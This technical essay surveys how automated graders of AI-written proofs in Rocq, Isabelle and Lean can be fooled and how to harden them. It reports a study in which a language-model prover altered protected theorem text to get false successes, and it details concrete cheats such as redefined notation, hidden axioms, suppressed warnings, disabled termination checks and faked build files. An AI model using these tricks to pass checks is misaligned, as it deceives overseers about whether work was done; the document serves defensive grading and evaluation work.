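`Build` holds because the lemma follows from its own assumption. The target name is still present, and no forbidden command appears. Only the comparison of protected text fails, since the `assumes` line lies outside the editable region. Woodcock and colleagues call this a false success. A grader that checked only the build would have wrongly accepted the proof.

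The researchers ran each task three times under each of five workflows, for a total of 180 runs. Workflows that allowed up to four attempts sent the model Isabelle's new error message after each failure, and a run ended as soon as Isabelle accepted a candidate.

| Workflow | Valid repairs (of 36) | False successes | Tasks repaired at least once (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, whole theory, no error message | 22 | 0 | 10 |
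| One attempt, whole theory, with error message | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Four attempts, whole theory, error message from the start | 31 | 3 | 11 |
| Four attempts, whole theory, error message after first failure | 32 | 3 | 11 |
| Four attempts, proof body only, error message from the start | 29 | 0 | 10 |

Isabelle accepted 144 final candidates, of which 138 were valid. In the other six, the model had changed protected text, adding an assumption in one and deleting text around the proof in five.

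All six false successes came from two tasks, one of which no workflow solved. In the two workflows with four attempts at the whole theory, eight runs on these tasks ended without a valid repair, and six of those were false successes. The model overstepped mostly where it could not find a proof, and in training, those are the problems on which a trick would stand out from the other attempts. On the same two tasks, the proof-body interface produced as many valid repairs as each of those workflows, and its other runs failed without a false success.

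The proof-body interface had no violations by design, because the model could return only a proof body and the contract check ran before Isabelle did. It produced two fewer repairs than the closest whole-theory workflow (29 against 31) and used more tokens (544,099 against 479,387). Both missing repairs belong to a single task. A likelier cause than the ban on other edits is that the interface also hid the rest of the theory from the model. The ban can't have prevented the repairs, since every valid repair in the experiment changed only the proof region. Letting the model read the whole file but write only the proof, as ProofCoder does, might recover them.

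With twelve tasks and one model, a gap of two repairs is too small to estimate how much the restriction reduces successful repairs in general. In a later, exploratory comparison, the proof-body interface reached 33 of 36 with worked examples in the prompt, but the researchers had also changed the service that ran the model.

The contract still allows some escape hatches inside the proof. The published example forbids `sorry`, `oops`, `axiomatization` and `oracle` but allows `by eval`. The scan for commands also skips quoted text, where embedded ML appears.

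### The same text with a different meaning

CAPRI can rely on comparing text because it compares everything outside the proof. Comparing only the line that states the theorem is much weaker, as this Rocq file shows:

```
Notation "x + y" := (Nat.mul x y) : nat_scope.

Theorem n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| m IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
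Qed.
```

The same script proved n + 0 = n earlier, but + now means multiplication, so the theorem is that n times 1 equals n. Rocq prints the theorem as n + 1 = n because it uses the newest notation that fits.

Isabelle users found such tricks long before prover models did. *Competitive Proving for Fun* (Haslbeck and Wimmer, 2019) describes a server for proof contests that the two first tried on expert colleagues in Munich. The organisers wrote a file of definitions and a check file, and each contestant submitted a file that Isabelle read between the two. The check file restated the theorem and derived it from the contestant's version. The colleagues soon got the server to accept a proof of False. Their simplest trick was to define a new constant, also named False, as True. Isabelle then took "False" in the check file to mean the new constant.

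Other contestants redefined syntax or introduced coercions. A coercion is a function that the proof assistant silently inserts where an expression has the wrong type. Many Rocq libraries use a Boolean test where a proposition is expected, and a coercion converts it. A model that can define this coercion can make it turn every test into the proposition True.

An import can bring in any of these changes from another file. It can also change which kind of number a formula is about. In Rocq, 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 is false for natural numbers, where 1 − 2 is 0, but true for integers, and an import can change which of the two is the default. Viennot and colleagues ban added imports because they can hide redefinitions. Liu and colleagues allow imports from MathComp, a large mathematics library, and Prosa, a scheduling library built on it, and assume that neither alters the lemma. That is reasonable for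 files that already use MathComp. Allowing these imports in an ordinary Rocq file would be riskier, because MathComp gives ≤ on natural numbers its own definition. This definition is equivalent to the standard one, but the checker cannot detect that.

Extra hypotheses can also come from a block around the theorem. In Rocq such a block is a section:

```
Section Extra.
Hypothesis H : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
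Theorem n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
Proof. exact H. Qed.
End Extra.
```

Inside the section, the theorem has exactly the assigned statement. When the section closes, Rocq adds the hypothesis to the theorem as a premise, so the statement becomes "if n + 1 = n for every n, then n + 1 = n for every n". An audit after `End Extra` lists no assumptions, because the hypothesis is now part of the statement. Isabelle's locales, which are named contexts with their own assumptions, work similarly. Outside the locale, the theorem has those assumptions as a premise.

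A checker can't ban sections, because legitimate proofs use them. For example, Liu and colleagues give a typical scheduling lemma, which states that a job still running at a given time has not yet finished. Its proof relies on a section hypothesis that no job receives more service than its cost. The checker instead has to compare the statement as it stands after the section closes.

### Comparing elaborated statements

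These tricks change how a statement is elaborated without changing its text. The comparison should therefore use the elaborated statement, with notation expanded and coercions inserted. Comparing text can also flag a statement as changed when its meaning is the same. *ProofPatch* (2026) gives the example of a Lean library change that rewrote statements in a shorter notation, which changed their text but not what the elaborated statements meant to the kernel.

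Asking a language model to compare the text of the two statements doesn't rule out a change in meaning. The agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) has a reviewer model that must answer "True" if the Lean statement is identical to the original. A file that redefines + would pass this check because the text of the statement stays the same.

Lean's programming interface gives direct access to elaborated statements. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that records a hash (a short fingerprint) of every declaration's statement before an agent starts, and rejects the agent's work if any statement changes. Hashing the statement alone can miss a change to a definition it mentions, because the definition's name stays the same. The checker in *OPAL* (2026) therefore also hashes the project's own definitions that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean's Comparator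 tool checks that a submission proves the same statement as a trusted file.

In Rocq, the kernel can do the comparison. Software Foundations, a textbook series for Rocq, supplies a grading script with each chapter, which tests whether a student's theorem has the expected type. The script reads that expected type after importing the student's file, though, so a redefined notation could alter both sides, as it did in Munich. It is safer to compile the target before the model starts:

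```
(* Task.v, compiled before the model starts *)
Definition target : Prop := forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.

(* Check.v, compiled afterwards *)
Require Task Submission.
Definition checked : Task.target := Submission.n_plus_one.
```

Rocq elaborates `target` before it reads any of the model's text, so no later notation, coercion or import can change it. The last line compiles only if the submitted theorem's type matches `target` after the kernel unfolds definitions and computes where necessary. This check rejects the aborted theorem, the redefined `+` and the theorem with a section hypothesis. The model must not be able to edit `Task.v` or any file that it uses.

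Haslbeck and Wimmer built the Isabelle counterpart after their colleagues' exploits. A command at the end of the definitions file saves Isabelle's logical context, its record of existing constants and types. The check file uses a second command to read the theorem in that context, where False is the standard constant again. Neither command is part of standard Isabelle, so a grader has to supply both. A grader can also use ML to read the elaborated statement and any remaining hypotheses directly from a `thm`, and compare them with the original.

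When an agent writes a whole library, it may have to invent the definitions and theorems itself, in which case there is no complete set of statements to compare. For such projects, Viennot and colleagues compile a separate test suite against the agent's files and audit the assumptions of each test. When the main theorem is known in advance, as in Paraskevopoulou's compiler project, it is enough to fix that theorem and the definitions it depends on. The agent can then freely change the intermediate lemmas, because the main theorem can't be proved from lemmas that are too weak.

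## Finding unfinished proofs and added axioms

A file can state the assigned theorem exactly and still not prove it. The comparison file `Check.v` would accept a theorem that ends in `Admitted`, because it checks only the theorem's type, which is the same whether or not the theorem is proved. A grader therefore also has to find out which assumptions the theorem depends on. Each system has an assumption audit, but Isabelle's doesn't report axioms, and any audit is of little use until the build has checked every proof.

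### One open lemma in three systems

Suppose the author of a Rocq file leaves the false lemma n + 1 = n open and uses it to derive 1 = 0:

```
Lemma n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
Admitted.

Theorem one_is_zero : 1 = 0.
Proof. exact (n_plus_one 0). Qed.

Print Assumptions one_is_zero.
```

The second proof has no gap of its own. It applies the lemma to 0, which gives 0 + 1 = 0, and the kernel computes 0 + 1 to 1. `Qed` accepts it, and the batch compiler finishes without an error or a warning. Only the output of the last line reveals the problem:

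```
Axioms:
n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n
```

According to Rocq's manual, `Print Assumptions` displays the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on. When there are none, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context".

Here is the same development in Isabelle, with the output of its audit below it:

```
lemma n_plus_one: "n + 1 = (n::nat)"
  sorry

theorem one_is_zero: "1 = (0::nat)"
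  using n_plus_one [of 0] by simp

thm_oracles one_is_zero
```

```
oracles:
  skip_proof
```

And in Lean:

```
theorem n_plus_one (n : Nat) : n + 1 = n := by
  sorry

theorem one_is_zero : 1 = 0 := n_plus_one 0

#print axioms one_is_zero
```

```
'one_is_zero' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean also warns when a declaration uses `sorry`, but if a theorem relies on a lemma that uses it, the warning appears only on the lemma. The theorem compiles without a message because its own proof contains only the lemma's name. `#print axioms` follows all such references. Lean's *Axioms* explains that if one proof uses another that relies on an axiom, the command reports the axiom for both.

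Rocq's output is the most informative of the three because it includes the missing lemma's name and statement. Lean uses the axiom `sorryAx` for every gap, so its output is the same whether one lemma is missing or fifty. Isabelle's output similarly lists `skip_proof`, but it can also include the skipped proposition if the user has set Isabelle to record more of each derivation. Either kind of output is enough for a grader that only has to accept or reject proofs.

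All three queries report an error if the theorem doesn't exist, so auditing a theorem by name also catches cases where it silently disappeared, as in DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs.

### What each command leaves behind

In Rocq, the tactics `admit` and `give_up` both skip a goal so that the author can work on the next one. According to Coq's manual, the author can then close the proof only with `Admitted`, which gives up on proving the theorem.

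`Admitted` declares the theorem's whole statement as an axiom. *How to leave a goal unfinished in Coq* notes that Rocq then discards any partial proof. A theorem with 500 lines of proof and one skipped goal is therefore recorded in the same form as a theorem with no proof, and an auditor who lists the axioms it depends on will find the theorem itself among them. `Abort` abandons the theorem and adds nothing to the environment.

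Rocq keeps no separate record of axioms that began as unfinished proofs. According to the Coq manual, `Axiom`, `Parameter` and `Conjecture` are equivalent. Using any of them in place of the `Admitted` lemma would produce the same audit. In an interactive session, Rocq prints a line such as "n_plus_one is declared" for the new axiom, but a batch compile doesn't print this line.

Inside a section, `Hypothesis` and `Variable` only add a premise to the theorem, as in the section `Extra` earlier. Outside any section, they declare an axiom that other files can refer to only by its full name. Coq's *Functions and assumptions* lists a warning for this case, "is declared as a local axiom", but a warning alone doesn't stop the build.

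Isabelle is stricter about placeholders by default. According to its reference manual, `sorry` is a "fake proof" that is allowed only in interactive work or when the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. Without that option, a batch build that contains `sorry` stops with the error "Cheating requires quick_and_dirty mode!".

The code behind `sorry` is short. Makarius, in *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, registers an oracle called `skip_proof`, whose function returns its input unchanged: any proposition that goes in comes out as a theorem. (Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's long-time maintainer, signs his code with his first name.) When Isabelle reaches a `sorry`, it takes these steps:

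1. It collects the current goal and the assumptions in force at that point.
2. It forms the proposition that the assumptions imply the goal.
3. It gets this proposition back from the oracle as a `thm`.
4. It supplies the assumptions and uses the result to close the goal.

The kernel records the oracle's name in the `thm`. Each later inference that uses this `thm` copies the name into its result, which is why `skip_proof` appears in the audit of `one_is_zero`.

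None of these steps tests whether `quick_and_dirty` is on. The test belongs to the `sorry` command, so a proof that calls the underlying function directly passes an ordinary batch build:

```
lemma n_plus_one: "n + 1 = (n::nat)"
  by (tactic ‹Skip_Proof.cheat_tac \<^context> 1›)
```

`thm_oracles` still lists `skip_proof`, because the mark comes from the oracle. A model could also write `declare [[quick_and_dirty]]` above the lemma and then use plain `sorry`, since a theory file can set that option itself. An Isabelle build can therefore succeed even if a proof was skipped, so the grader still has to run the audit.

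Turning on `quick_and_dirty` also makes the audit unreliable. With the option on, Isabelle saves time by skipping some of the proofs it normally carries out when a user defines a data type or a recursive function. Suppose a file defines a function that always returns 0 and then proves, without skipping any steps, that its values at 5 and 7 are equal. In a batch build with the option on, that theorem can still depend on `skip_proof`. A grader that turned the option on to get past an unrelated `sorry` could then no longer tell a fake proof from a real one. The grader should build with the option off and treat any attempt to turn it on as a reason to reject the file.

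`oops` abandons a proof and leaves no theorem, like `Abort` in Rocq. The steps before it must still succeed in a batch build. Buday (2016) put `oops` after a failing proof step to show a failed attempt in a printed document. The editor recovered from the error, but `isabelle build` didn't. In reply, Andreas Lochbihler explained this requirement and suggested adding a question mark to the failing proof method, which makes Isabelle treat its failure as a success. This is harmless before `oops` because `oops` discards the attempt.

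In Lean, a theorem proved with `sorry` has `sorryAx` in its proof term, and the build passes with a warning. Graders that rely on this warning have a problem besides the fault in Lean 4.9, because a model can suppress the warning. The `#guard_msgs` command, used mainly in tests, captures the messages of the command after it, and its documentation shows how to drop the `sorry` warning while leaving errors in place. If a model puts this command before an unproved theorem, the build passes without a warning, but `#print axioms` still reports `sorryAx`. Adding an axiom with `axiom` doesn't cause a warning, but `#print axioms` lists the new axiom by name.

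| Command | What enters the environment | Message | Batch build | Audit of a theorem that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq: `admit` or `give_up`, then `Qed` | Nothing | Error about an incomplete proof | Fails | No theorem to use |
| Rocq: `Admitted` | The statement, as an axiom | "is declared", interactive only | Passes | Name and statement |
| Rocq: `Abort` | Nothing | No warning | Passes | No theorem to use |
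| Rocq: `Axiom`, `Parameter`, `Conjecture` | The statement, as an axiom | "is declared", interactive only | Passes | Name and statement |
| Isabelle: `sorry` | A theorem marked with `skip_proof` | Highlighting in the editor, error in a batch build | Fails unless `quick_and_dirty` is on | `skip_proof` |
| Isabelle: `oops` | Nothing | No warning | Passes if the earlier steps succeed | No theorem to use |
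| Isabelle: `axiomatization` | The statement, as an ordinary theorem | No warning | Passes | Nothing |
| Lean: `sorry` | A theorem that cites `sorryAx` | Warning | Passes | `sorryAx` |
| Lean: `axiom` | The statement, as an axiom | No warning | Passes | Name |

### Axioms that Isabelle's audit leaves out

The entry for `axiomatization` is the most dangerous one in the table. Suppose the author of the Isabelle example replaces the open lemma with this:

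```
axiomatization where
  n_plus_one: "n + 1 = (n::nat)"
```

The proof of `one_is_zero` works as before. The batch build passes with `quick_and_dirty` off, and `thm_oracles one_is_zero` lists no oracles. The command misses the axiom because, in Isabelle's source code, the function behind it collects oracles from the theorem's derivation, and an axiom isn't an oracle.

It is surprising that the audit records oracles but not axioms, because the two are closely related. Manual text for Isabelle (2008) compares an oracle to an infinite supply of axioms and stresses that Isabelle does not check whether the oracle's results are correct. The audit probably records only oracles because a reader can find an axiom written out in the theory, whereas an oracle computes its theorems while the system runs. That was sensible for files that people read, but it works badly for a grader that reads only the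 audit.

Once declared, an axiom in Isabelle is hard to tell apart from a proved theorem. An older edition of Isabelle's manual labels the `axiomatization` command "(axiomatic!)", but the facts it creates carry no such label. On the Isabelle mailing list, Christian Sternagel showed this to Barrow in passing when he displayed two axioms with `thm`, the usual command for looking up theorems. Isabelle had stored both in its theorem database.

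A grader can get the missing information from the ML function `Theory.all_axioms_of`, which returns a theory's axioms, including those inherited from other theories. The list is long because Isabelle also implements ordinary definitions as axioms, so defining a constant c adds its defining equation to the list. The grader therefore has to compare two lists. If the model was supposed to write only a proof, the grader can build the original task file with `sorry` in the gap, build the submission, and check that both have the same axioms, since a proof needs no new ones. If the model was also allowed to write definitions, the grader must then separate the new definitions from the new assumptions.

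This comparison covers every axiom in the theory, so it may reject a file over an axiom that the target theorem never uses. Isabelle can also show which axioms a particular theorem uses if it records full proof terms, but this requires much more memory. For grading, comparing all the axioms seems good enough, because a model asked for a proof is unlikely to add an axiom that the proof doesn't use.

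Printing the list of oracles has a practical drawback as well: the build succeeds whatever the list contains. A separate theory that imports the submission can turn the audit into a test:

```
theory Check imports Submission begin
ML ‹
  if null (Thm_Deps.all_oracles @{thms one_is_zero}) then ()
  else error "one_is_zero depends on an oracle"
›
end
```

The build now fails if the theorem depends on any oracle. `has_skip_proof`, in the same module, looks only for skipped proofs, so it would accept a theorem that relies on another oracle. In Lean, `#guard_msgs` in a trusted file can make the build fail unless `#print axioms` prints exactly the expected text. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` only prints, so the grader has to parse its output.

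### Searching for forbidden words

Many graders search the submitted text for words such as `Admitted`, `sorry` and `axiom`. *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on the Rocq forum, lists such a search among the usual safeguards. The search is quick to run and catches bare placeholders, but a proof can be unfinished even if the file contains none of the listed words.

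Rocq's *admit.v*, a file in the source package of the standard library, needs only two lines for this:

```
Axiom proof_admitted : False.
Ltac admit := case proof_admitted.
```

The first line assumes `False`, and the second redefines `admit` as a case analysis on it. Since `False` has no cases, nothing remains to prove, and the tactic closes any goal. `Qed` then succeeds because the proof term is complete and has the right type. Up to Coq 8.4, the built-in `admit` worked in much the same way. If these two lines are in an imported file, searching the submission for `Axiom` or `Admitted` finds nothing, but `Print Assumptions` reports `proof_admitted : False`.

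People use such tricks for good reasons. *How to leave a goal unfinished in Coq* recommends an axiom named `cheating`, which asserts that every type has an element, and a tactic named `cheat` that applies it. Someone who wants to run a half-finished definition can close its open goals this way and keep the parts already written, which `Admitted` would discard. The page tells readers to check afterwards with `Print Assumptions` whether the definition still depends on `cheating`.

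In Lean, Mathlib's *Control flow* describes `stop`, a tactic that discards the rest of a proof. It uses `sorry` internally, so the user doesn't have to type the word. Lean also accepts `admit` as another name for `sorry`. In Isabelle, the direct call to `Skip_Proof.cheat_tac` contains neither `sorry` nor any other forbidden command. A longer list of forbidden words would catch these examples, but all three systems let users define new names and notation, so no list can be complete.

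Word searches also reject files that have no unfinished proofs or added axioms. A searched word may occur in a comment or in a name, such as `admitted_jobs` in a scheduling library. `Parameter` inside a Rocq module type only describes what a module of that type must supply, and `Hypothesis` inside a section is routine. An abandoned attempt that ends in `Abort` or `oops` is harmless if a real proof follows.

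Some commands look dangerous but are not. `exact_no_check` supplies a proof term without checking that its type matches the goal. Rocq's manual demonstrates it on the goal False, using a term that proves True. Rocq reports that no goals remain, but the kernel compares the types at `Qed` and rejects the proof. Honest authors use the tactic to save time, because the kernel will check the term later. Banning it would reject valid proofs without blocking any false ones, provided that the grader accepts a proof only after `Qed` succeeds.

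Parsing the file into commands, as the checker for ProsaBuddy does, avoids false alarms from comments and identifiers. But it doesn't show whether the lemmas a proof cites, which may be in other files, are themselves proved. In Rocq and Lean, a word search is therefore best used to discard obvious failures before the audit. In Isabelle, the search for `axiomatization` matters more because `thm_oracles` won't reveal one that the search misses, but comparing the lists of axioms is more reliable.

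A participant in the Rocq forum discussion warns that `Print Assumptions` can mishandle modules, Rocq's system for grouping and parameterising definitions, and recommends `coqchk`, the separate checker now called `rocqchk`. According to Rocq's manual, the checker prints its own list of assumptions when run with the `-o` option.

### Choosing an allowlist of axioms

The simplest policy for Rocq would be to accept a theorem only if the audit prints "Closed under the global context". Some formal verification projects can work under this policy, but it would reject much of ordinary mathematics. Rocq's core logic doesn't include the principle that every proposition is either true or false, which mathematicians use without comment. It also lacks function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input. The standard library provides both as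 axioms, and its real numbers rely on function extensionality and classical axioms. The audit of a correctly proved theorem about real numbers will therefore usually list several axioms.

Lean has three standard mathematical axioms, and even simple proofs can depend on them:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a type has an element, one can obtain such an element.
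- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation.

Lean's documentation gives the example of a function that returns the next odd number, where the proof of correctness depends on all three axioms. In Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle that most users work in, the base theories include classical logic, function extensionality and a choice principle. The allowlist for Isabelle/HOL is in effect the axioms that existed before the model's file.

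A grader should compare the audit with a list of permitted axioms and reject everything else. A list of forbidden axioms is much weaker, since the model can invent new ones. An audit that looks only for `sorryAx`, like the one the tree-search study ran on DeepSeek's proofs, would miss `axiom n_plus_one`. It would also miss the proof in Wieser's *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (2025), which uses an axiom named `cheating` to justify replacing one function with another in compiled code, then runs that code to "verify" that 1 = 2. The audit of that proof listed only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom that records trust in compiled code, and omitted `cheating`. A list permitting only the three standard axioms would still have rejected the proof, because `Lean.ofReduceBool` isn't one of them.

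In Rocq it isn't enough to compare names. The library's axiom `classic` states that for every proposition P, either P or its negation holds. A model could declare its own:

```
Axiom classic : forall P : Prop, P.
```

This axiom asserts that every proposition is true. A grader that checks only for the name `classic` in the audit would accept it. The grader has to compare the axiom's full name, including the file it comes from, or, better, its elaborated statement. This trick is harder in Lean, which rejects a second axiom with the same full name as an existing one.

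The permitted axioms must also be consistent with one another. Lean's documentation gives an example where they are not. It involves an axiom stating that if a function f works on lists of every type, then applying f to a list before or after applying some function g to each element gives the same result. This is true in many programming languages, where f can't find out the type of a list's elements and so can only rearrange, drop or repeat them.

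With Lean's standard axioms, however, one can define a function f that returns the empty list if the input list's element type is the natural numbers, and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Suppose a list has one element of a different type, and g sends that element to 42. Applying g first gives [42], which f then empties. Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and g then turns it into [42]. The axiom says that both orders give the same result, so the empty list equals [42], which is a contradiction.

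Someone who works only with programs in which f can't inspect types might reasonably want this axiom. But a grader that allowed it together with `Classical.choice` would accept proofs of anything. The same concern comes up in the Rocq forum discussion, about libraries that quietly assume incompatible axioms. The safest choice is a combination of axioms that experts have already studied, kept fixed for the whole benchmark. If different problems need different axioms, each problem should have its own list, so that a model can't combine axioms from different lists.

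An allowlist also catches proofs that rest on axioms in the problem file itself, such as the unsound ones in ProverBench.

### Proofs that the system has not checked yet

An audit reports what the proof assistant has recorded, and both Rocq and Isabelle can record a theorem before checking its proof. This speeds up development because later work usually needs only the theorem's statement.

Rocq does it on request. The command `rocq compile -vos` writes a `.vos` file, which resembles a `.vo` file except that Rocq has skipped all opaque proofs, meaning those that end in `Qed`. The following theorem gets through, although its proof fails in an ordinary compile:

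```
Theorem n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

A second option, `-vok`, runs the skipped proofs and produces an empty `.vok` file if they succeed. But it checks only the file it is given and loads the `.vos` versions of any files that file imports. A grader that ran `-vok` on `Check.v` alone would find that `Submission.n_plus_one` had the right statement and accept it, even though Rocq had never run the proof in `Submission.v`. An audit at that point couldn't help, because a skipped proof gives it no lemmas to follow.

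Running `-vok` on every file would catch the failed proof, but according to the manual, users should still produce ordinary `.vo` files in the end. One reason is that `-vos` collects fewer constraints on universe levels, Rocq's ranking of types. The `.vok` files are also easy to fake because they are empty. A model that can write to the build directory could create one, and a build tool that relies only on file dates would then skip the check.

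Ordinary compilation has neither problem. In the source code of Coq 8.14, the batch compiler waits for all outstanding proofs, checks that none is still open at the end of the file, and only then writes the complete `.vo` file. For grading, the rule is to delete all compiled files that the model could have created or changed and build fresh `.vo` files for the submission and everything it imports.

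Isabelle's editor defers proofs automatically, which can alarm newcomers. Weisberger (2022), in *qed succeeds in Isar proof with error*, tried to prove by induction that n = Suc n, where `Suc` gives the next number. The induction step holds, because if n equals n + 1, then n + 1 equals n + 2. The base case, 0 = 1, is false, and Isabelle marked an error there. But at the closing `qed`, the editor showed no error and displayed the false statement as a theorem. The `thm` command also displayed it.

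Mathias Fleury, an experienced Isabelle user, answered that Isabelle assumes earlier steps have finished without errors so that it can process a file in parallel. The same happens when a proof method is stuck in an endless loop. The editor colours that step purple to show that it is still running, but lets the user go on and cite the theorem. Weisberger observed that the error was obvious in a short example but would be easier to miss in a long proof.

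*Parallel Proof Checking in Isabelle/Isar* (Wenzel, 2009) describes the mechanism. Isabelle spends most of its time on a theory checking proofs, and a large project may contain hundreds or thousands of proofs that can be checked independently. Isabelle therefore reads the definitions and statements in order and turns each proof into a future, a value that another thread computes in the background. Creating a future always succeeds, even if its computation will fail. The failure appears only when the program calls `join`, which waits for the result and raises any error.

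In Weisberger's example, Isabelle had the statement of the theorem and a future for its proof, so the editor could show the statement straight away. The word "theorem" in the editor's output is therefore provisional. A grader that checks a live Isabelle session only for that word would accept n = Suc n. Showing the statement early doesn't make Isabelle's logic unsound, since the proof still has to succeed before the work is finished.

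A finished batch build removes the doubt, because `isabelle build` waits for every proof and fails if any of them fails. Lukas Stevens confirmed in the same discussion that the build would reject Weisberger's file. A proof that never terminates keeps the build from finishing, so the grader must set a time limit and count a timeout as a failure. It must also check that the build option `skip_proofs` is off, since this option treats every proof in the session as a `sorry`.

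In 2016 a participant on the Isabelle developers' list reported, under the title *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, that ML code could exploit pending proofs in parallel checking to create a circular argument, in which a tactic waits for a theorem that depends on the tactic's own result. Wenzel replied that something might be wrong "at the very bottom" and that he still had to look into it, but that normal tools had never triggered the problem. Waiting for the build to finish deals with failed and stuck proofs, but it doesn't by itself rule out this kind of circularity, which requires ML code written for the purpose.

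## Detecting disabled termination, positivity and universe checks

A Rocq file can prove a contradiction without a placeholder or an axiom if it turns off one of three checks on definitions. These checks make sure that recursive functions terminate, that data types don't refer to themselves in a paradoxical way, and that no type contains itself. `Print Assumptions` normally shows when a theorem depends on an unchecked definition, but it has missed this dependency in several known cases, including one that became public in August 2026.

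### Termination

A proof by induction in Rocq is a recursive function. To prove a statement for S m, the function calls itself on m and extends the proof it gets back. `nat_ind`, the induction principle used in the earlier proof of n + 0 = n, is defined this way. If such a function could call itself on the same number, its proof of the statement for n would assume the statement for n, which is circular.

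The guard condition rules this out. Each recursive function has a decreasing argument, and every recursive call must receive a smaller part of that argument, such as m when the argument is S m. A natural number contains only finitely many successors, so the calls must end.

Coq's manual gives a concrete version of the function `f` mentioned earlier, which "proves" False by calling itself. With the guard check off, `f` is enough to prove that n + 1 = n:

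```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
Set Guard Checking.

Theorem n_plus_one : forall n : nat, n + 1 = n.
Proof. intro n. destruct (f n). Qed.

Print Assumptions n_plus_one.
```

```
Axioms:
f is assumed to be guarded.
```

Rocq normally rejects `f` because `f` calls itself on `n` instead of on a part of `n`. With the termination check off, the kernel accepts `f n` as a proof of `False` without running it, and `destruct` uses that proof to close the goal.

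The guard condition also rejects some functions that do terminate, such as the manual's example, the Ackermann function. To compute `ackermann (S m) (S n)`, it first computes `ackermann (S m) n`, then calls itself on m and that result. The inner call lowers only the second argument, while the outer call lowers the first but may raise the second. Neither argument shrinks in every call, so the guard condition rejects the definition whichever argument the author picks as the decreasing one. The usual solution is to nest one recursive function inside another, so that the outer one decreases in m and the inner one in n.

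If the author turns off the check instead, the direct definition compiles and the audit prints "ackermann is assumed to be guarded". This is the same message as for `f`, although the Ackermann function is harmless, so an auditor learns from it only that the check didn't run.

A command that makes Rocq compute `f 0` never finishes, because Rocq unfolds a recursive function when its decreasing argument starts with a constructor, such as 0 or S. A grader's time limit should therefore cover its own checks as well as the model's proof.

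### Positivity

A badly formed data type can lead to a contradiction even if no function calls itself:

```
Inductive bad : Type := wrap : (bad -> False) -> bad.
```

An element of `bad` contains a function that turns any element of `bad` into a proof of False. If Rocq accepted this type, the contradiction would take three steps:

1. Define a function g that takes an element b of `bad`, extracts the function inside b and applies it to b. The result is a proof of False, so g has type `bad -> False`.
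2. Since g has this type, `wrap g` is an element of `bad`.
3. Apply g to `wrap g`. The result is a proof of False.

The definition resembles the sentence "this sentence is false": `bad` has an element exactly if it has none.

Rocq prevents this with a condition called strict positivity. A constructor's argument may be a function that returns elements of the new type, but not one that takes them as input. A tree whose nodes have one branch for every natural number is allowed, because its constructor takes a function of type `nat -> tree`. `wrap` breaks the rule because its argument is a function that takes elements of `bad` as input.

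The word "strict" refers to cases such as this one:

```
Inductive A : Type := pack : ((A -> Prop) -> Prop) -> A.
```

`A -> Prop` is the type of properties of elements of A, so `pack` takes a property of such properties. This leads to a contradiction, even though A appears here in the input of an input, which looks less dangerous than `bad`. For every property P of elements of A, `pack` turns the property "being equal to P" into an element of A. Different properties give different elements, so A would have at least as many elements as there are properties of its elements, which is impossible by Cantor's theorem.

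Some honest authors find strict positivity inconvenient. For example, someone modelling a programming language in Rocq might want to represent that language's functions as Rocq functions from terms to terms. Strict positivity doesn't allow a data type of terms to contain such a function, because the function takes terms as input.

### Universe levels

In Rocq, types themselves have types. The type of `nat` is `Set`, and larger collections of types are called `Type`. If `Type` were an element of itself, Rocq would be inconsistent, as Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 for a similar system. Rocq therefore divides `Type` into levels called universes, each of which belongs only to higher ones.

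Users usually write `Type` without a level, and Rocq works out which levels have to be above which others. An example in Rocq's manual applies the identity function to itself. Rocq gives the two copies of the function separate levels, u and u0, and records the constraint u0 < u. It keeps all such constraints in the universe graph and rejects a definition if its constraints contradict those already there, for instance by requiring u < u.

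Antonius Hurkens published a shorter version of Girard's paradox in 1995. In outline, it works like this:

1. Define a type U by a statement that covers every type X.
2. Since `Type` contains every type, including U, use U itself as X. This gives a way to turn each element of U into a collection of properties of elements of U, and a way back.
3. Use these two translations to define what it means for one element of U to come before another. Then construct an element for which one argument shows that it can't come before itself and another shows that it does.

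The last step resembles the older Burali-Forti paradox, in which the collection of all well-ordered sets would have to be longer than itself. Universe levels block step 2 because a type that quantifies over every X at level u must itself be at a higher level, so it can't take the place of X.

### The settings and what the audit reports

Boulier (2019), in *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, proposed a setting for each check, and the settings arrived in Coq 8.11. Per-declaration versions came later. The audit prints a different message for each check:

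| Check | Setting | For one declaration | Message in `Print Assumptions` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | `Unset Guard Checking` | `bypass_check(guard)` | "f is assumed to be guarded" |
| Positivity | `Unset Positivity Checking` | `bypass_check(positivity)` | "bad is assumed to be positive" |
| Universes | `Unset Universe Checking` | `bypass_check(universes)` | "U relies on an unsafe hierarchy" |

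A setting applies to every definition that follows it, until the author turns the check back on or the current module ends. The attribute `bypass_check`, a label in front of a definition, affects only that definition. The command-line option `-type-in-type` turns off universe checking for the whole run, which, according to Rocq's manual, "makes the logic inconsistent".

The checks can also be turned off in two ways that leave no trace in the submitted file. One is the command-line option `-unset`, which can turn off any of the three. The other is a startup script, which Rocq can load from the user's home or configuration directory and run as if it were at the top of the file, even in a batch compile. A model that can write to one of these directories could use the script to turn off a check. The grader should therefore choose the command line itself and include `-q`, which prevents Rocq from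 loading the script.

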